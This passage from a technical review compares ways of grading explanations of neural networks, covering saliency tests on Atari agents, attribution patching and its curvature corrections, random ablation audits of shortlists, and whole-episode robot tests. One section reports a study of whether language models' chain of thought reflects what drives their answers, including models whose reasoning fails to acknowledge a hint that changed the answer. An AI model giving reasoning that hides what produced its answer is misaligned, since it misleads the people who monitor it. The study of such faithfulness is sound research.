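Both studies tested blur maps and SARFA on a DQN agent for Breakout. In XRL-Bench, blur maps did better on three of the four tests. In the insertion test, blur maps did better when the output was the Q-value and SARFA did better when it was the advantage, regardless of the fill. But SARFA used black circles in that comparison. When SARFA also blurred the image, the Q-value scores under black fill were almost equal, at 3.00 and 3.04, so most of the original gap in those scores came from how the two methods changed the image, not from their formulas.

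Xiong and colleagues used each method's default settings, while Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations and chose those that did well on the insertion test itself, using a small set of Pac-Man frames. The scores from Huber and colleagues therefore show what each method can achieve after tuning for this kind of test.

Deletion and insertion can also rank methods differently on the same agent. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods in six environments. One was RISE, which covers random parts of the image many times and averages the results. For Ms. Pac-Man, SARFA did better than RISE on deletion (18.8% against 26.2%, where lower is better) but much worse on insertion (15.6% against 45.7%, where higher is better).

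The same paper shows that grading by intervention can become circular. Its new method, VisionMask, trains a network to produce saliency maps. The network's loss is lower when the agent still chooses the same action after a background value replaces everything outside the highlighted area. VisionMask came first in 11 of the 12 deletion and insertion comparisons. Its maps do seem to have the property these tests measure, but unlike SARFA, RISE and LIME, it was trained on a closely related objective.

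### Interventions can also mislead

A defender of gradients could point out that a half-covered frame is unlike anything the agent met in training, so the agent's response to it may have little to do with how the agent plays. Some of Huber and colleagues' agents gave a fully covered frame a higher Q-value than the original. In Breakout, when the covered areas were filled with noise and the Q-value was the output, every method in their main comparison had a negative average score. Zuo and colleagues also warn that altered inputs may have no physical meaning, though their own tests alter the inputs too.

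The same objection applies to the saturated policy. Suppose $x_1$ always stayed between 1 and 3 during training. Setting it to zero would create an observation the policy had never received. Replacing it with any value in that range would leave the margin at 4.5, while setting $x_2$ to zero would lower the margin to 4. If zero is a normal value for $x_2$, then $x_2$ is the input whose ordinary variation affects the margin, and the gradient gives the more accurate grade. Setting $x_1$ to zero correctly shows what the network would compute there, but that may not be what the investigator wants to know.

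Greydanus and colleagues pointed out that gradients also have this problem. Atrey and colleagues avoided it by editing the game state, but not every game allows this.

### A case where gradients matched expectations and masking did not

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) studies another kind of explanation, the chain of thought that a language model writes before its answer. It examines whether the answer depends on that reasoning or comes straight from the prompt.

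Their gradient measure starts with $g_t$, the size of the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to token $t$. It then takes the share that falls on the reasoning tokens $C$:

$$\text{Grad-Nec}=\frac{\sum_{t\in C} g_t}{\sum_t g_t}.$$

A companion measure, Grad-DE, is the share that falls on the prompt. The masking measure, KL-Nec, blocks the answer's attention to the reasoning and computes the KL divergence between the answer probabilities with and without the block. If the model's answer depends on its reasoning, Grad-Nec and KL-Nec should both be high.

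Researchers compared Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B on science questions, using only cases in which a hint in the prompt had changed the model's answer. Four other language models judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Qwen's reasoning did so in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek's in 54.3%, so the researchers expected Qwen to look more faithful. Both gradient measures ranked Qwen higher, but KL-Nec ranked DeepSeek higher by a statistically significant margin.

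Ranking two models in the expected order is weak evidence that the gradient measures are more accurate, because there are only two possible orders and a measure could match the expected one for unrelated reasons. For instance, Grad-Nec adds up gradients over tokens, so a model that writes longer reasoning can score higher even if no single token matters more. If each token has the same gradient and the prompt has 100 tokens, 400 tokens of reasoning account for 80% of the total and 900 account for 90% (leaving out the answer's tokens).

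The expected order may also be wrong, because a model may mention the hint in its reasoning and still take the answer directly from the prompt. Blocking the reasoning would then change little, so a low KL-Nec would be correct.

A second experiment is more convincing. Jia and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic problems with hints, using ordinary reinforcement learning and four modified versions meant to make the answer depend on the reasoning. They changed the hint's value in either the prompt or the reasoning and measured which change affected the answer more. With ordinary training, the prompt's effect increasingly exceeded that of the reasoning. With three of the modified versions, the reasoning had at least roughly as much effect as the prompt, and the fourth improved less consistently. The gradient measures also distinguished the modified versions from ordinary training, so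 in this experiment they agreed with the results of intervening on the hint.

The researchers found another problem with masking in a model trained to repair code. A related KL measure of reliance on the prompt varied strongly with the model's certainty about its answer, while Grad-DE changed more smoothly. One likely reason is that certainty shrinks all the gradients together, and this common factor cancels when Grad-DE divides one sum by another. However, changing more smoothly doesn't necessarily make Grad-DE more accurate.

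### When both grades are correct

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that many such conflicts are not measurement errors. They rewrite eight published criteria, including PGI, PGU and insertion, in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They also prove that three well-known criteria can reverse one another's rankings. Two are comprehensiveness, which tests whether the score falls when the selected inputs are removed, and sufficiency, which tests whether the score stays high when only those inputs are kept.

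A policy with redundant inputs shows how these two conflict. Let

$$m=6\cdot\mathrm{clip}(x_1+x_2,0,1)+0.5\,x_3-2,$$

with all three inputs at 1, so that $m=4.5$ and the agent goes left.

| Explanation | $m$ without the named input | $m$ with only the named input |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 4.5 | 4 |
| $x_3$ | 4 | −1.5 |

Comprehensiveness ranks $x_3$ higher, because removing $x_1$ changes nothing while $x_2$ remains. Sufficiency ranks $x_1$ higher, because $x_1$ alone is enough to make the agent go left. An explanation that only highlights an input doesn't specify whether the agent needed that input or whether the input was enough on its own.

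Shanklin and colleagues therefore want evaluators to justify a criterion by how the explanation will be used. Their example is the notice that an American lender must send when it refuses credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. A Shapley rule gives each of the first two factors 2, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. A lender dividing up responsibility and an applicant looking for an error in the record could reasonably want different notices.

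Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *DeepFaith*. They note that faithfulness metrics often conflict, but prove that a single explanation can be optimal for ten of them at once if a certain condition holds. There must be one assignment of scores to inputs that gives, for every collection of input sets, the strongest possible correlation between a set's total score and the effect of removing that set.

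The policy above does not meet this condition. Removing $x_2$ alone has no effect and removing $x_3$ alone lowers the margin by 0.5, so $x_3$ needs a higher score than $x_2$. But removing $x_1$ and $x_2$ together lowers the margin by 6, while removing $x_1$ and $x_3$ together lowers it by only 0.5, so $x_2$ needs the higher score. No set of scores can satisfy both requirements. Guo and colleagues train a network to get as close as possible to the ideal explanation and report the best overall results across their ten metrics. That may be useful in practice, but the conflict remains for a policy with redundant inputs.

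### Comparing SHAP and gradient scores with steering

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared attributions with interventions inside GPT-2 small. They trained two classifiers, called probes, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the features of a sparse autoencoder for one layer. One probe was linear and the other a small neural network. For each probe, they scored 116 features with SHAP, integrated gradients, and the gradient multiplied by the feature's distance from a baseline.

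They then steered GPT-2 by increasing one feature at a time at the end of the review. The output was the logit for "wonderful" minus the logit for "awful". The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects, using their absolute values for importance and their signed values for direction.

| Probe | Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, integrated gradients, gradient × distance | 0.256 | −0.054 |
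| Linear | Probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Neural network | Gradient × distance | 0.197 | −0.031 |

The first row covers three methods because they are identical for a linear probe. After correction for multiple tests, only 0.256, 0.410, 0.279 and 0.278 were statistically significant. For the neural-network probe, the three methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, well above their correlations with steering. This is direct evidence against treating agreement between attribution methods as a sign that they are right.

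The scores describe a probe, but the researchers measured effects on GPT-2's own output, so the low correlations do not show that the methods explained the probes badly. For the linear probe, each score is exactly the change in the probe's output when a feature moves from the baseline to its actual value. If these scores do not match the steering effects, one likely reason is that GPT-2 uses the features differently from the probe.

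The result for direction has a simpler explanation. The linear score for feature $j$ is

$$w_j\,(\bar x_j-\bar b_j),$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $\bar x_j$ is the feature's average over 2,000 test sentences and $\bar b_j$ is its average over 100 baseline sentences. Both samples come at random from the same data, so the two averages should be nearly equal, and chance largely determines which is larger. Suppose a feature has a positive weight and averages 0.48 in the test sentences and 0.50 in the baseline. Its score is negative, even though increasing it always makes the probe's output more positive.

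The probe weight, which is the linear probe's gradient, does not depend on this difference and had the highest correlation with direction. Steering adds to a feature, so the signed gradient is the natural predictor of the direction of steering's effect. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared scores for individual sentences, which also avoid the averaging, with ablation effects among active features. The scores' correlations with direction were positive but small, at 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the neural network.

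### Tests on known mechanisms

Researchers who already know what causes an output can grade an explanation against that knowledge. Xie and Al-Moubayed did this in part by editing sentences, either adding a clause that expressed a sentiment or deleting the one word that did. They then checked whether the explanation's scores identified the features whose activation had changed. SHAP scored 0.792 for additions and 0.520 for deletions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They suggest that a deletion makes small changes to many features. The edits show which text caused the change in output, but not how its effect passed through the network.

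Greydanus and colleagues added hint pixels to Atari frames, which provides a similar test for agents. We know what the cue is, but not how its influence passes through the trained network.

The differentiable Atari console of Maier and colleagues goes further because every part of it is known. They took the idea from a 2017 study by Jonas and Kording, who applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor and found meaningful-looking structure, but did not recover how the chip works. Unlike that microprocessor, the console supports gradient methods.

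In Space Invaders, the console's plain gradient misses the joystick's effect on the cannon, so a grader who used it as the reference would mark down an explanation that correctly described that effect. The surrogate gradient described earlier does find the cannon, but Maier and colleagues had chosen to smooth the cannon's position, so this result is less surprising than if the method had found the cannon unaided.

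The surrogate gradient also depends on the console's temperature setting, which controls how widely a discrete choice spreads in the backward pass. A higher setting lets gradients reach further across the screen, so there is no unique surrogate gradient to use as a reference. Grading other gradient methods against the surrogate gradient at one setting would bring back the circularity. The console's known wiring and an exact rerun with a different joystick input are safer references.

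Maier and colleagues have so far checked the gradients on only one control path in one game, and they have not used the console to grade attribution methods. Adding a trained agent would leave part of the problem unsolved, because the route through the policy from the screen to the joystick would still be unknown, even though the route from the joystick to the screen would be known.

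## How can magnitude be used as a first filter, and its errors caught?

Researchers seldom know a trained policy's mechanism well enough to check an explanation against it, but they can usually ablate or patch some of its units. A magnitude proxy can help them choose which ones. Kramár and colleagues rank all components by attribution patching, then run real activation patches from the top of the list down. This soon exposes components that rank too high, but misses those that rank too low to be patched. Researchers can improve the attribution scores so that fewer important components rank low, and they can test a random sample of the unpatched components to estimate how many important ones the ranking missed.

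### Adding the curvature term

Zhang and Wang improve the estimate by adding the second-order term of the Taylor expansion. If patching moves an activation by $d$, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\Delta_2 = g\cdot d+\tfrac12\,d^\top H d,$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives through all the later layers. For an activation of 1,000 numbers, $H$ has a million entries. The formula needs only the product $Hd$, called a Hessian-vector product, which describes how the gradient changes as the activation starts to move along $d$. Two backward passes are enough to compute it:

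1. The first pass gives $g$. The program keeps a record of this calculation so that it can differentiate $g$ in turn.
2. The program multiplies $g$ by $d$, treats the result as a new output and runs a second backward pass from it, which gives $Hd$.

Multiplying $Hd$ by $d$ and halving the result gives the curvature term. In the earlier example of an attention head whose query-key product is $20X^2$, setting $X$ from 3 to 0 lowers the product by 180, but the gradient predicts a drop of 360. Here $g\cdot d = 40X\cdot(-3) = -120X$, and its derivative, −120, is $Hd$. Multiplying this by −3 and halving gives a curvature term of +180, so the corrected estimate is −360 + 180 = −180, the exact change.

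Zhang and Wang also use the curvature term to flag doubtful estimates. Their reliability score is the size of the correction relative to the original estimate:

$$\tilde R=\frac{|d^\top H d|}{2\,|g\cdot d|}.$$

Despite the score's name, a high value means the estimate is unreliable. The score in the example is 180/360 = 0.5, above the threshold of 0.3 used in much of the paper.

One correction may not be enough if the curvature itself changes along the way. The multi-step version divides the move into $K$ equal steps and recomputes both derivatives at the start of each:

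$$\hat\Delta_K=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[g_k\cdot\frac{d}{K}+\frac{1}{2K^2}\,d^\top H_k d\right].$$

For a smooth function, doubling the number of steps quarters the error bound. The extra steps can make a difference, as with the saturated attention head from earlier, whose key patch lowers the output by 4.4.

| Estimate | Predicted fall in output |
|---|---|
| Gradient only | 0.017 |
| One correction | 0.10 |
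| Five steps | 4.8 |
| Real patch | 4.4 |

The reliability score at the starting point is about 5, which correctly flags the key. After a single correction, however, the estimate is still 44 times too small.

The score can also be zero even when the estimate is bad. This happens if the head starts with its attention split evenly between two positions, because the softmax has no curvature at that point. Raising one match score by 10 then gives a predicted increase of 2.5 in the attention weight, although a weight cannot exceed 1 and the true increase is 0.5.

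### How much the correction helped

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on 14 combinations of language model and task. Their main measure is the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Without correction, this error ranged from 7% to 69%. The table gives six of the 14 results. In the later-year task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17".

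| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| GPT-2, later year | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |

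According to the paper's text, a single correction reduces this error by 72% to 90% for attention heads. In the full table of results, the median reduction is about 26%, and in one case the error more than doubles. The higher figures match a different measure, the median over all heads, most of which have little effect. Someone looking for the most influential components should expect the smaller reductions.

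On factual recall, even five steps removed only 6% to 23% of the error. Curvature may not be the only cause. Integrated gradients along the same path would be exact with enough points, but with ten points the error for Pythia-410M was still 63.91%. The output may change very abruptly along the path, or the gradient calculation may differ from the real patch in some other way.

The correction can still recover individual components that a shortlist would otherwise miss. One attention head in GPT-2 small, which detects repeated names, ranked 7th of 144 by true effect (0.765) but 27th by attribution patching (0.174). The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, and the head's reliability score of 1.32 marked it as doubtful. Without the correction, the head would have made a shortlist of 30 but not one of 20.

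Zhang and Wang tested the score as a warning on 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as bad if its relative error was above 50%. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the estimates, including 89% of the bad ones, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad. Out of 1,000 estimates, that would mean 400 flags, 256 of them false alarms, and about 18 bad estimates missed. In another test on the same model, the same threshold flagged only 7% of components, so a threshold needs checking on each new set of components.

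The score also requires the same Hessian-vector product as the correction. A researcher who has scored a component therefore already has its single-step correction, so flagging can save only further work, such as extra steps or a real patch. Zhang and Wang report that selective correction achieved 97% of the gain with 28% of the computation on GPT-2, but the 28% does not seem to include computing the scores.

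### Spending the time on real patches instead

A real patch of one component takes one forward pass and gives the exact effect. Correcting the estimate for that component alone takes at least two backward passes and gives only an approximation, so correction saves time only if one product serves many components. Zhang and Wang describe such a shared calculation, which took 2.8 times as long as plain attribution patching on Pythia-410M. However, a shared product also includes interactions between components. Suppose the output is $a_1a_2$ and both activations move from 1 to 0. Either move alone lowers the output by 1, which the gradient predicts exactly. The shared product is computed with both activations moving together, so it adds an error of 0.5 to each estimate.

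Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, measured how large these interactions can be. For the median of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads, the interactions were 77 times as large as the head's own curvature. They also timed the separate corrections. One Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 real patches, partly because patches run efficiently in batches. In Gemma-2-9B, a five-step correction of 256 neurons took 169 seconds per layer on the indirect object task, while patching all 14,336 neurons took 125 seconds.

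This paper's alternative, Guided-AP, uses a few real patches to estimate the errors in attribution patching. It estimates every neuron's effect with attribution patching and sorts the neurons into eight groups by the size of the estimate. It then patches 64 neurons spread evenly over the groups and adds the median of their errors to the estimate for every unpatched neuron. Another 192 patches are used on the neurons with the largest estimates. The table compares Guided-AP with two other ways of using 256 patches in Gemma-2-9B, with errors scaled so that the first row is 1.

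| Patches | Correction to the other neurons | Indirect object | Factual recall | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 largest estimates | None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 largest estimates | Their median error | 1.93 | 0.97 | 1.80 |
| 64 spread out, 192 largest | Median error of the 64 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

Using the top-ranked neurons' errors to correct the estimates nearly doubled the overall error on two tasks, because those neurons were not typical of the rest. With equal running time, Guided-AP's advantage over patching only the largest estimates was about the same, at 17% to 26%. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten most influential neurons, so Guided-AP mainly improved the estimated sizes of the many smaller effects.

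Zhang and colleagues also learned each attention head's average error from 50 prompts and used it to correct the head's estimated average effect on 100 new ones. On factual recall, this cut the error by 75% to 79% in the two models they tested. For Qwen2.5-7B on the indirect object task, it raised the error by 52%. They had mostly measured heads on prompts where the estimates were large, and the errors there may not have been typical. Where the correction helped, they projected that it would save more computation than it required after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. A game or robot episode contains many similar frames, so a policy could reach that number quickly, but they tested only language models.

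### Auditing a shortlist of 20 units out of 500

None of these corrections shows how many important units a shortlist missed. Suppose a policy has 500 units and a researcher ablates the 20 with the highest proxy scores. The researcher decides beforehand that a unit matters if mean-ablating it lowers the logit margin by at least 0.5 on average over a set of frames. Fifteen of the 20 meet this criterion, so the other five are false positives.

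These 20 results give no information about the other 480 units. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this for any filter, such as a search that selects documents for legal review. Two networks could give identical results for the 20 units even if none of the other 480 matter in one network and all of them matter in the other, so no calculation from the shortlist alone can tell the networks apart.

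The researcher therefore also ablates 30 units chosen at random from the 480. If three of them matter, the estimated rate is 10%, or about 48 important units that the shortlist missed. Because the sample is small, the exact binomial 95% interval is wide, from 2.1% to 26.5%, or roughly 10 to 127 units. The shortlist, with its 15 important units, probably contains between 11% and 60% of all the important ones, with a central estimate of 24%.

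If none of the 30 matter, some of the 480 still might. With $n$ random ablations and no finds, the upper 95% limit on the rate is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For $n=30$ this is 9.5%, so up to about 46 important units may remain. An exact calculation for drawing without replacement gives 44. Tighter limits require many more ablations. To rule out five or more missed units, the researcher would have to ablate 216 of the 480 and find none that matter, and ruling out even one would take 456.

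The limits hold only if the researcher fixes the shortlist before seeing the audit results. A researcher who finds three missed units, changes the ranking to include them and counts the same 30 ablations again will underestimate how many units the new ranking misses. The old sample can help improve the ranking, but auditing the new ranking requires a fresh sample. Sampling each layer separately can show whether the proxy misses more units in some layers than in others, as Ye's gradients seemed to do in the last layer of the sorting networks.

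Kramár and colleagues describe a different test for networks with far too many units to sample one by one. In each run, they patch a random subset of the components outside the shortlist. For each component, they compare the average effect of runs that patched it with that of runs that did not, and calculate an upper limit on its true effect. Every run provides information about every component, but the method assumes that effects roughly add up, and the limit is less trustworthy when they do not.

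### Removing groups

An audit that ablates one unit at a time can miss backups like those described earlier. *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that removing the three main name movers in GPT-2 small changed the margin between the right and wrong names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight documented backup heads compensated. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

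The paper's method ranks heads by how much their effects grow after this removal. It ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best gradient score from the intact network. The figure fell to 40% when the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the method depends on removing the right heads first.

In the 500-unit example, the researcher can remove the 15 confirmed units together and repeat the 30 random ablations while they are gone. A unit may be a backup if its effect grows, or may oppose the main units if its effect shrinks, like the heads that *Every Ablation Is a Dose* describes.

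The researcher can also set all 480 unlisted units to their means together. If the margin falls sharply, either the shortlist leaves out units the policy needs, or the combined change has pushed the network into an unfamiliar state. If the margin stays the same on every test frame, the shortlist is probably enough for those frames, although positive and negative effects among the 480 could cancel out.

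### Checking whole episodes

These tests usually measure the effect on a single decision, but a policy's actions change what it sees next, so the next step is to test the policy on whole tasks. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* is a good example of this. It patched only the opening moment of each episode, then tested whether its restricted policies could complete whole tasks.

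The number of episodes determines how small a change such a test can detect. With 3,000 simulated episodes, each MolmoBot success rate had a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points. On the real robot, the restricted π0.5's success rate was three points higher than the original's, but with only 100 attempts each, its true rate could be from about 10 points lower to 16 points higher.

Success rates can also hide changes in behaviour. The median time for a successful attempt, averaged over seven tasks, fell from 34.9 to 26.5 seconds with the restricted version of π0.5. The restriction saved little computation, so the researchers attribute the drop to the policy carrying out the tasks differently. An episode test should therefore also record measures such as time taken, path and collisions.

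### When a proxy is enough

Magnitude is safest to use for shortlisting, because a false positive wastes only one ablation and a random audit can limit the number of misses. Kramár and colleagues advise using gradient estimates mainly for small components such as neurons and attention heads. Whole layers are usually few enough to patch directly. A study that claims its shortlisted units are special should compare them with random units of similar activation, as Cho and colleagues did.

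A proxy can also help researchers track trends within one model, such as the share of saliency on the bricks as a Breakout agent trains. If gradients are always larger in one layer than another, that bias largely cancels when researchers compare the same layer at two points in training. The logit margin is a better output to use than the action probability, whose gradients shrink as the policy becomes more certain. A few ablations at the start and end of training can confirm that the trend is real.

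Comparisons between layers or models need interventions, because the proxy's error can differ between them. For example, Wulff and Cangelosi found that attribution patching matched real patching closely in GR00T N1.7 but hardly at all in π0.5. Attribution patching therefore can't reliably rank these two models by how much they rely on an instruction.

A claim that a policy does not use some input or unit needs even more evidence. A gradient can be zero because of saturation, ablation can have no effect because of redundancy, and about 46 important units could remain after 30 ablations find none. Anyone making such a claim should state which outputs, replacement values and situations they tested, and should also run group ablations.

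Safety claims should rest on whole episodes in which the researcher changes the thing the claim is about. To support a claim that a robot stops when a person steps in front of it, the researcher has to put a person or a realistic dummy in its way and count failures. The audit formula applies here too. After a hundred independent trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be up to 3%, and getting that limit below 1% takes 299 trials. These limits apply only to situations like those in the trials, so a robot tested in good light could still fail in the dark.
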